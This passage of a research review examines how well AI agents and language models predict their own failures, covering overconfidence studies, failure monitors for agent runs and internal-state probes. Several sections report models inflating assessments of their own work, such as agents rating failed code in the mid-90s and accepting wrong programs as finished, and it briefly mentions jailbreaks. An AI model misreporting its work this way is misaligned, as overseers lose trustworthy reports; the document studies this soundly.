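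Low profits could come from bad estimates or from bad decisions. Each contract gains $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails, the same equal weighting as in AA-Omniscience's net score, so a contractor who cares only about average profit should accept when the chance of success is above 50%. If a model states 80% for contracts with a true chance of 40%, its estimate implies an average profit of 60 cents per contract, but the actual average is a loss of 20 cents. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all decisions were consistent with accepting a contract when the model's stated estimate was above a fixed threshold. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, and the main problem was that the estimates were too high.

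The thresholds also suggested that the models were risk-averse. A model that accepts a contract only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70% acts as though losing a dollar matters 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. If many of its estimates are just above the threshold, a small drop in confidence makes it decline many more contracts, as happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The thresholds may instead be high because the models discounted their own inflated estimates. We can't distinguish this from risk aversion using the decisions alone.

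The game tests only a limited kind of self-knowledge. The models had all solved the same easy tasks and failed the same hard ones, so a model could play well by judging how hard a task was for models in general.

### Estimates after every tool call

For longer tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked agents to fix 499 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs reported in open-source software. An agent could make up to 70 tool calls per bug, such as running a command. After each call, it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the bug, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The instructions said that accurate estimates mattered more than fixing the bug.

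Only four of the ten models tested had a significantly higher AUROC after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

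The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and then fell below its starting value. They quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence on the other tasks slowly caught up. For example, average confidence on eventual successes might rise from 70% to 90% in the first ten calls and stay there, while on eventual failures it rises from 65% to 70% in the first ten calls and to 90% over the next forty. The gap would grow from 5 points to 20 and then disappear. For several Sonnet models, AUROC rose again when they were asked to reflect on the finished work.

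### A second copy of the model as judge

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt a repair and a second copy estimate the chance of success. The second copy could read files but could not change them or run the code. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the project. It then read the record of the first copy's actions at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, and the finished repair afterwards.

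The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines across about four files. The table includes a second kind of judge, which Kaddour and colleagues told to look for bugs in the finished repair. Brackets show 95% intervals where the researchers reported them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
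| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after bug search | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

After working on the tasks, the models estimated their chances of success at, on average, two to three and a half times their actual success rates. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

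For all three models, predictions made before the work had a higher AUROC than those made after it, even though the later judge had more information. But each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, so the intervals are wide and the differences could be due to chance. One task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how a finished patch (a set of code changes) might mislead a judge. The early judge estimated a 45% chance of success because the worker would need to know the exact name of an option inside another program. The later judge saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

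### Falling confidence in the middle of a task

The judges' estimates of the chance of success fell as the runs progressed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. From the one-quarter point to the three-quarter point, GPT's average fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

Falling confidence is a useful warning only if it falls further in runs that will fail. Here, average confidence in successful runs stayed within about five percentage points of average confidence in failed runs throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in the failed ones. Stopping every run in which confidence dropped would therefore have ended successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini may be a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

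The lower estimates still improved calibration for GPT, whose expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19. GPT succeeded on only 35% of tasks, so lowering nearly all its estimates brought them closer, on average, to its actual success rate. But its AUROC was 0.53 at both the first and last checkpoints. The checkpoints would also be hard to place in real use, because nobody knows when an agent is halfway through a run until the run ends.

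### Asking the judge to look for bugs

Telling the judge to look for bugs lowered its average estimates by about 12 to 15 points. The share of failed repairs given at least 70% confidence fell from 72% to 45%. One failed patch made a small change that added a field to a list. The ordinary judge gave it 85%. The bug-hunting judge read further, found that another part of the program would leave the field out of its output, and gave it 25%.

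Such cases suggest that the search can find real errors, but a lower average could also mean that the judge lowered its estimates for all repairs, whether or not they worked. For GPT, the prompt lowered the estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, and the AUROC did not improve, so the estimates were no better at distinguishing the two.

Simple rescaling produced better-calibrated estimates than the bug search. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to estimates with known outcomes, then uses it to convert estimates into probabilities. It gave a calibration error of 0.01 on GPT's ordinary estimates, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Like temperature scaling, it does little to identify more failures. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, most of the rescaled estimates would have to be fairly close to 35%, the overall success rate.

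For the other two models, the search may have added some information. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed repairs and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. Their AUROCs rose too, but the differences between failed and successful repairs were not statistically significant. The search cost 52 cents per repair, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

### Where the two studies disagree

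Both studies found widespread overconfidence, but their results differ on how confidence changes during a task. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study became more confident, while the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study became less confident. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues' models rated their own work in the conversation where they were doing it. Kaddour and colleagues' judges read another copy's unfinished work and were prompted to consider signs of confusion. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause is hard to isolate.

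The studies also differ on whether seeing the finished work helps. In Barkan and colleagues' study, the AUROC rose significantly for four of the ten models, but in Kaddour and colleagues' study it tended to be lower after the work. Barkan and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they used five times as many tasks, and the differences Kaddour and colleagues found were not significant. Seeing the finished work can evidently improve an estimate, but it didn't for most models.

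### A hard task or a bad run

Neither study can show whether a model recognised that a particular run was going wrong, because each model attempted each task only once. A model could get a good AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that scores every run by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs get the same score.

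Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore calculated a within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task by the same model. They trained monitors on features of the agents' behaviour, such as error messages and repeated actions. The table shows results for about 80,000 runs by three older Llama models. A turn is one round of action and response.

| Turns observed | Ordinary AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
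|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The monitors learned something about these weak models' runs, but mostly late in each run. For 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC was still about 0.50, or chance level, after 20 turns. The ordinary AUROC was about 0.67, so a developer who looked only at that figure might think the monitor could pick out bad runs. SAFE's alarms after a robot's first step had a similar limitation.

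Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 runs that included the same Qwen3-Coder runs. They trained a small language model to predict failure, but its within-task AUROC was 0.50 after the agents had produced and read 20,000 tokens. By then, 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs had already run tests. The researchers also simulated stopping the least promising runs and starting again with the remaining budget. Letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 combinations of settings. Restarting discards what the agent has learned about the project, and the new run may also fail.

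Restarting can help more when the new run has access to the earlier run's edits. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop runs, then offered the interrupted run's edits to a new one. Srinivasan and colleagues cite that paper's finding that the success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with the saved edits, but only to 66.8% when the new run started from scratch.

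The best response to a likely failure depends on its cause. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, recommend stopping or asking a person if the task is too hard, switching models if the model is too weak, and retrying only if the run went badly. They tested how well monitors predicted failure in seven models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. After 20 steps, the monitors had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the task reached 0.92, but those results wouldn't be available for a new task. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and the model's general ability, the monitors did not measurably improve the predictions.

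Training an agent to estimate its own chances produces a similar pattern. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model when the confidence it stated at each step matched the eventual outcome. In text-based games, the model learned to recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

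### Results for newer models

Newer models are much stronger than those in the Barkan and Kaddour studies but still often fail on hard tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on *sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 engineering tasks, and passed 52% of its attempts. A model's results on the same task also vary between attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where each agent attempted each task five times, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks but on all five attempts for only 9. For the other 38, even an exact estimate of the probability of success, made before each attempt, could not have distinguished the successful attempts from the rest.

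In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success before attempting tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. They ran each task 32 times to measure the true success rate. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. The other two models, both small, overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32.

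GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21 on the easier set, where it succeeded 73% of the time. Predicting a 73% chance of success on every task would have scored no worse than 0.20. GLM-5.2's estimates were less accurate overall than this constant prediction, although they may still have ranked the tasks usefully.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to score their own work after they rebuilt a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores on hidden tests by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, often by more than 10 points, but that may be because its work scored about 97 on average rather than because it could spot its failures. On one especially hard program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed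 about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5, respectively.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a stricter test of after-the-fact judgement. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, that the same model had written for the same request. Task difficulty was the same within each pair, so it could not help the reviewers. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. The wrong programs were hard cases because the models that wrote them had already submitted them as finished.

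The coding agents also had trouble judging their own work. They submitted it once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake. A simple outside check helped more. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents "verification failed" after each failed request and allowed one repair, the share of chains that ended with fully working code rose from 51% to 59%.

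## Reading correctness from a model's internal states

A language model's stated confidence is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Its internal states may contain more information about correctness, and a probe can turn them into a confidence score. SAFE used a probe to detect robot failures, and Kumaran and colleagues used one to predict Gemma's verdicts on its own answers.

### How a probe works

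Researchers usually build a probe in five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer them.
2. For each question, record the internal state at a chosen layer and token, such as the middle layer at the last token of the question.
3. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Fit a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts the label from the internal state.
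5. Test the classifier on held-out questions, which played no part in the fitting.

A logistic regression multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the internal state, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing the weights and the constant that minimise

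−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the label of answer i and pᵢ is the probe's probability that it is right. This sum penalises confident mistakes most. The language model itself stays the same, whereas Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole network to produce P(IK).

Suppose an internal state has only two numbers. They are (4, 1) and (1, 4) on two questions the model gets right, and (2, −1) and (−1, 2) on two it gets wrong. Neither number separates the groups by itself, but their sum is 5 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one. A logistic regression might produce weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −3. Then z, the weighted sum plus the constant, is 2 for the right answers and −2 for the wrong ones, which gives success probabilities of 88% and 12%. For a new question with the internal state (2, 2), z is 1 and the probe predicts a 73% chance of success.

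A real internal state has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred questions can easily pick up patterns that occur only by chance. Researchers limit this by penalising large weights or by compressing the internal states first. Even the toy example needs the penalty, because its two groups separate perfectly. Without it, larger weights would always fit the four labels better, and the probabilities would move towards 0% and 100%.

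### Which layer and token to read

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested an early probe of this kind on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false sentences by swapping in a wrong fact, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

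Accuracy depended on the choice of layer. For Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, average accuracy was 83% at the middle layer and 71% at the last. For OPT-6.7B, it was 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the last. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that early layers mostly process basic features of the text, while the last layer mostly serves to choose the next token. Asking OPT directly whether each sentence was true, with a few examples in the prompt, gave only 54% accuracy.

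The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences written by OPT, at 56% to 64% depending on the layer. It rated too many of them as true, and a stricter threshold raised the best result to 71%. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original results and then ran a harder test. They had each model answer trivia questions ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time, so that the probe could gain little from recognizing how hard a question was. The probe's average accuracy was below 60% at every layer they tested.

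How well a probe predicts correctness also depends on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely and fitted probes at many positions, from the end of the question to the end of the answer. The signal was strong just after the question and weakened as the answer went on, but it peaked at the words that contained the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table compares AUROCs for several signals on the same answers from the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

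| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score (logit) in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| P(True) for the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

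The probe at the exact answer was best every time, though its lead over the token score ranged from only 0.04 to 0.21. It also needs another language model to find the exact answer within the response. The probe at the end of the question was no better than the token score for Llama 3, and barely better for Mistral. Like any estimate made before the model answers, it can't distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one.

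A probe on the answer can also help with errors a model makes repeatedly, which semantic entropy misses. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one the probe rated highest. In some cases this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

### Probes that read only the question

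A question-only probe estimates, before the model answers, whether the answer will be correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They avoided multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and had each model always choose its most probable next token so that random sampling did not affect the outcome.

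Their probe was even simpler than a logistic regression. They averaged the internal states for questions the model got right (μ₁) and for those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference, w = μ₁ − μ₀, as a "correctness direction". A new question's score is its position along that direction:

score = (h − μ) · w ÷ ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. In the toy example the averages are (2.5, 2.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the direction is (2, 2), the same as the one the logistic regression found. The score is not a probability, but it can rank questions.

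On trivia questions, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.78 across the six models, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. But a classifier that received only a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text averaged 0.81 and beat the probe on five of the six models. So the wording alone was enough to predict many failures on familiar kinds of question. The probe beat this classifier on several other kinds of factual question, but not on school mathematics, where neither was much better than chance.

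Stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than the probe did. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the probe, which was trained only on trivia. Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions without being told they could, and the probe tended to score these questions even lower than the ones the models got wrong.

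Question-only probes can also predict whether a model will write a correct program. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt would pass its tests, compared with 0.66 from prompt length alone. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the researchers first removed the part of each internal value that prompt length could predict.

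Long reasoning makes it harder to predict from the question whether a model will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran the open model GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three levels of reasoning effort. They counted a problem as solved if the most common of five answers was right.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe, AUROC | Small neural network, AUROC | Word frequencies, AUROC |
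|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

More of the outcome may depend on what happens during the reasoning, which a question-only probe cannot measure. But at high effort the small neural network still reached 0.76 from the same internal states, so they still contained some information that a linear probe could not use. The figures for medium and high effort are also less certain than those for low effort, because fewer than one problem in ten went unsolved at those levels.

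### Early warnings with a threshold

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) used question-only probes to predict model behavior, such as refusing a request or breaking a required format. The probes read layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers at the last token of the input. Probes on the first quarter of a question's tokens performed close to chance, and consistency rose sharply near the end of the question.

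The system acted on a prediction only when the probe was confident enough. Ashok and May set the threshold at the lowest value for which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on held-back cases were right. If no threshold achieved this, the system made no predictions. The table shows how often the system made a prediction.

| Behaviour to predict | Share of inputs with a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing or complying with possibly harmful requests | 83% |
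| Answering or declining possibly unanswerable questions | 15% and 44% on two sets |
| Following or breaking a structured data format (JSON) | At least 8% on two sets, none on a third |
| Giving a high- or low-confidence answer | About 4% |

Ashok and May present the threshold as a form of conformal prediction with a provable bound, under the usual condition that new cases come from the same source as past ones. But unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, the rule above does not account for chance variation in the held-back cases. The share of correct predictions fell as low as 84% on the JSON task, so it is safer to treat 90% as a target than as a guarantee.

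These warnings can still be useful. The abstract of the conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) by 91%. The model can also skip its written reasoning when the probe can already predict the final answer. Across 27 sets of classification questions, this reduced computation by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 percentage points.

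However, probes for predicting whether Llama would get a multiple-choice question wrong performed close to chance. Ashok and May suggest that detecting such errors takes knowledge the model lacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did predict many wrong answers to trivia questions. Lucky guesses may also have contributed, since they make it harder to predict which multiple-choice answers will be right.

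### Gnosis and partial answers

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, which uses the last layer's internal states across the whole question and answer, whereas a probe at one token misses the rest of the response. Gnosis also uses the model's attention maps, which record how strongly the processing of each token draws on every earlier one.

These records grow with the length of the answer, so Gnosis first shrinks them to a fixed size, for example 192 positions for the internal states and a 256-by-256 grid for each attention map. Separate small networks then summarise the states and the maps, and a final network combines the summaries into a probability that the answer is right. Gnosis adds about 5 million parameters and leaves the language model unchanged.

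Ghasemabadi and Niu trained one version for each of five models, using about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. They labelled the answers automatically by comparing them with known solutions. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the five. The reward model is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, trained to score the quality of answers.

| Signal | Competition mathematics | Trivia | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) |
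|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Reward model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis takes about 25 milliseconds per answer, while the reward model takes 2.5 seconds when answers can be up to 24,000 tokens long. Gnosis's advantage was smaller on GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model tested. On that model, its AUROC on mathematics was 0.85, compared with 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. A judge that can solve the problems itself may find errors that are hard to detect from the answering model's internal states.

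Gnosis can also score an unfinished answer, although it was trained only on complete ones. With only 40% of a mathematics answer, it was about as accurate as the reward model and the final-token probe were with the complete answer. An operator could use such a score to stop a failing attempt early. But as with the coding agents' checkpoints, it is hard to tell in real use when an answer has reached 40% of its final length. The model may also have written a tentative solution by then, in which case Gnosis would be checking that solution rather than predicting whether the model will fail.

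A probe can also detect nearly every failure, but usually too late to prevent it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes that watch for a model getting stuck in repetitive text. On the models Llama and Apertus, the probes gave a warning before more than half of these failures began. On Mistral, they detected 99% of the failures, but the first alarm typically came after the repetition had started.

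### A model that repeats its layers

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested more carefully whether a probe can predict an answer before the model states it. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model with 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro passes each token through its 48 layers four times, instead of once as in an ordinary model, so researchers can see how the signal changes between passes.

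Earlier versions of the study used the text up to the line marked as the final answer, which was too late. In one set of logic puzzles, 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion in their reasoning. Kirin therefore ran a new test that used only the first 48 tokens of each response and excluded any that had stated an answer by then. On puzzles that asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown, the probe's AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities.

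The probe might only have recognised hard puzzles. Kirin tested this on 1,164 new puzzles by comparing the probe with a predictor that combined token probabilities with facts such as the number of logical steps and the length of the prompt. Both reached an AUROC of 0.68. Using them together gave 0.73, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

Comparing responses to the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. In 73 such pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (95% interval: 64% to 83%). It therefore detected something about the particular attempt, which the monitors of Qwen3-Coder's runs could not do. Much of this information was also in the visible text, since a language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, at 72%. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right response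 higher in only 53% of pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

In a separate test, Kirin used probes to pick the best of several finished answers. Random choice would succeed 28% of the time, while the probe at layer 8 succeeded 40% of the time after the first pass through the layers, 56% after the second and 63% after the third. When tested on the first pass, a probe fitted on the fourth pass also worked nearly as well as one fitted on the first. The signal therefore seems to grow stronger with each pass while keeping much the same form.

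When the 30% of logic answers that the probe rated lowest were withheld, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.2 percentage points. But when the model had answered a question several times, the early probe did not measurably improve predictions of correctness based on how well those answers agreed. The probe's main advantage over sampling several answers is that it needs only one attempt.

### What probes cost

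Using a probe requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can fit one to a model with public weights, but people who use a closed model through a website or API have to rely on its text and, where available, its token probabilities. The company that runs the model could fit a probe and show users the probe's score.

Developers also need reliably labeled answers, including enough wrong answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got useful results from as few as 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500. But wrong answers become scarce as models improve, just as failures do for robot monitors. Kirin had this problem with school mathematics, where Ouro was right 94% of the time. The held-out answers to 600 problems included only 21 errors, too few for the planned test, so Kirin had to start again with 2,000 problems.

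Fitting takes little compute once the labelled answers exist. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted their probe in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. For GPT-OSS-20B, producing the answers and training Gnosis took about 12 hours on two graphics processors and cost about $25.

Developers may have to repeat the work when the model changes, because the same position in two models' internal states may not represent the same thing. They can sometimes avoid this when the models are closely related. Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B had an AUROC of 0.93 on mathematics answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that model. Ghasemabadi and Niu found that transfer works best between models that write in a similar style, and less well from a model that reasons at length to one that answers directly.

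## What internal signals of correctness really track

A probe can predict errors by detecting properties that usually accompany correctness, rather than correctness itself. A model tends to be right when the question is easy, when it has recalled a stored fact, and when it would endorse its answer if asked. A probe trained on right and wrong answers could be tracking any of these, and on most questions they would all lead to the same prediction. Their predictions would differ on confident errors, which stated confidence and repeated sampling also tend to miss.

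### Question difficulty

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia results suggest that a probe can do well just by recognising questions that are hard for every model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, comparing probes on a model's own states with probes on other models' states. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. To predict whether each model answered correctly, the researchers trained one probe on that model's states at the end of the question. They trained separate probes on the states of the other two models and an embedding model (which turns text into a numerical summary) as these read the same question.

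On the full test sets, the outside probes did about as well as probes on a model's own states. On factual questions, only Gemma's own states gave an advantage, about 0.02 in AUROC. But Gemma's states were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' results, so they may simply represent questions better.

This result doesn't settle whether a model's states contain private information about its success, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose models A and B are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe on B's states perfectly predicts which questions B gets right. The same predictions would be correct for A on 800 questions, even though they contain nothing specific to A. A probe on A's states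 that was also correct on 800 questions would score the same, even if it used information found only in A's states.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared the probes on the questions where the two models' results differed. On the other 200 questions in the example, exactly one model is right. Knowing that a question is generally hard for models doesn't reveal which one, and the perfect probe for B is wrong about A every time. They still trained the probes on all the questions. If they had trained only on disagreements, a probe on B's states could have learned to predict A's result by predicting B's and reversing it.

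On these questions, a model's own states gave an advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was about 5%, measured as the share of the distance to a perfect score that it closed:

share closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) ÷ (1 − best outside AUROC)

The differences in AUROC are smaller. They ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 for the original three models in a version of the test that added the larger Qwen 3 32B. The published figures imply that the models' own states reached AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged over layers, so the private signal was real but weak. The comparison also favours a model's own states. If B's states contain a signal of B's own success, that signal helps an outside probe on ordinary questions but makes its predictions worse where the models disagree.

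The advantage did not appear in mathematics. One of the two sets had only 142 to 216 disagreements per pair of models, but the other had more than 2,500, so a shortage of cases can't explain the result. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a mathematics problem depends largely on the problem's structure, which any model can detect, while success on a factual question depends more on what a particular model has memorised. In line with this, the advantage for facts was close to zero in the early layers and grew from about layer 10 to 15 onwards.

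The researchers also reduced each question to its names and nouns. On the three factual sets, probes that read only these words kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' above-chance performance. Much of the signal therefore came from what the question was about.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had earlier concluded in *Generalized Correctness Models* that language models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly on MMLU, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 78.2% on the same task. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves. Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well. When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Qwen gets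 more MMLU questions right, so it was probably better at checking the answers against its own knowledge.

If self-knowledge adds so little, one predictor can work for many models. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on graded answers from eight models, giving it the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. Its AUROC was on average 0.04 higher than those of eight predictors each trained on one model's answers. For Llama 3 70B, it reached 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Llama's own P(True). For Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, it reached 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers. Removing the models' names from a simpler version of the predictor lowered its AUROC by only 0.005, so most of what it had learned applied to models in general.

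A probe that measures question difficulty can flag confident errors on the kinds of question that models often get wrong, but it will miss a confident error on an easy question. A predictor that sees the answer can catch that error if it has the relevant knowledge. But it is then checking the answer instead of reading the first model's internal state, and it may have the same knowledge gaps as the first model.

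### Successful recall

The private signal for factual questions may reflect whether a model has retrieved something from memory, rather than whether what it retrieved is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separate two kinds of factual error in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* A model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may give "Portland" as her birthplace because the sentence needs a city. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" has used a strong association with Obama that is wrong for this question, though it would produce the right answer about where he began his political career.

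The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model produces the answer, then measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

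They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The table shows AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
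| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors fairly well and associated errors badly. Answer probability was no better than guessing on associated errors, because a strong association concentrates the probability on a few answers whether or not they are right. The probes did slightly better than guessing, but not well enough to be practical. At one threshold, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors while flagging 7.5% of right answers. At the same threshold, the figures for associated errors were 60% and 32%.

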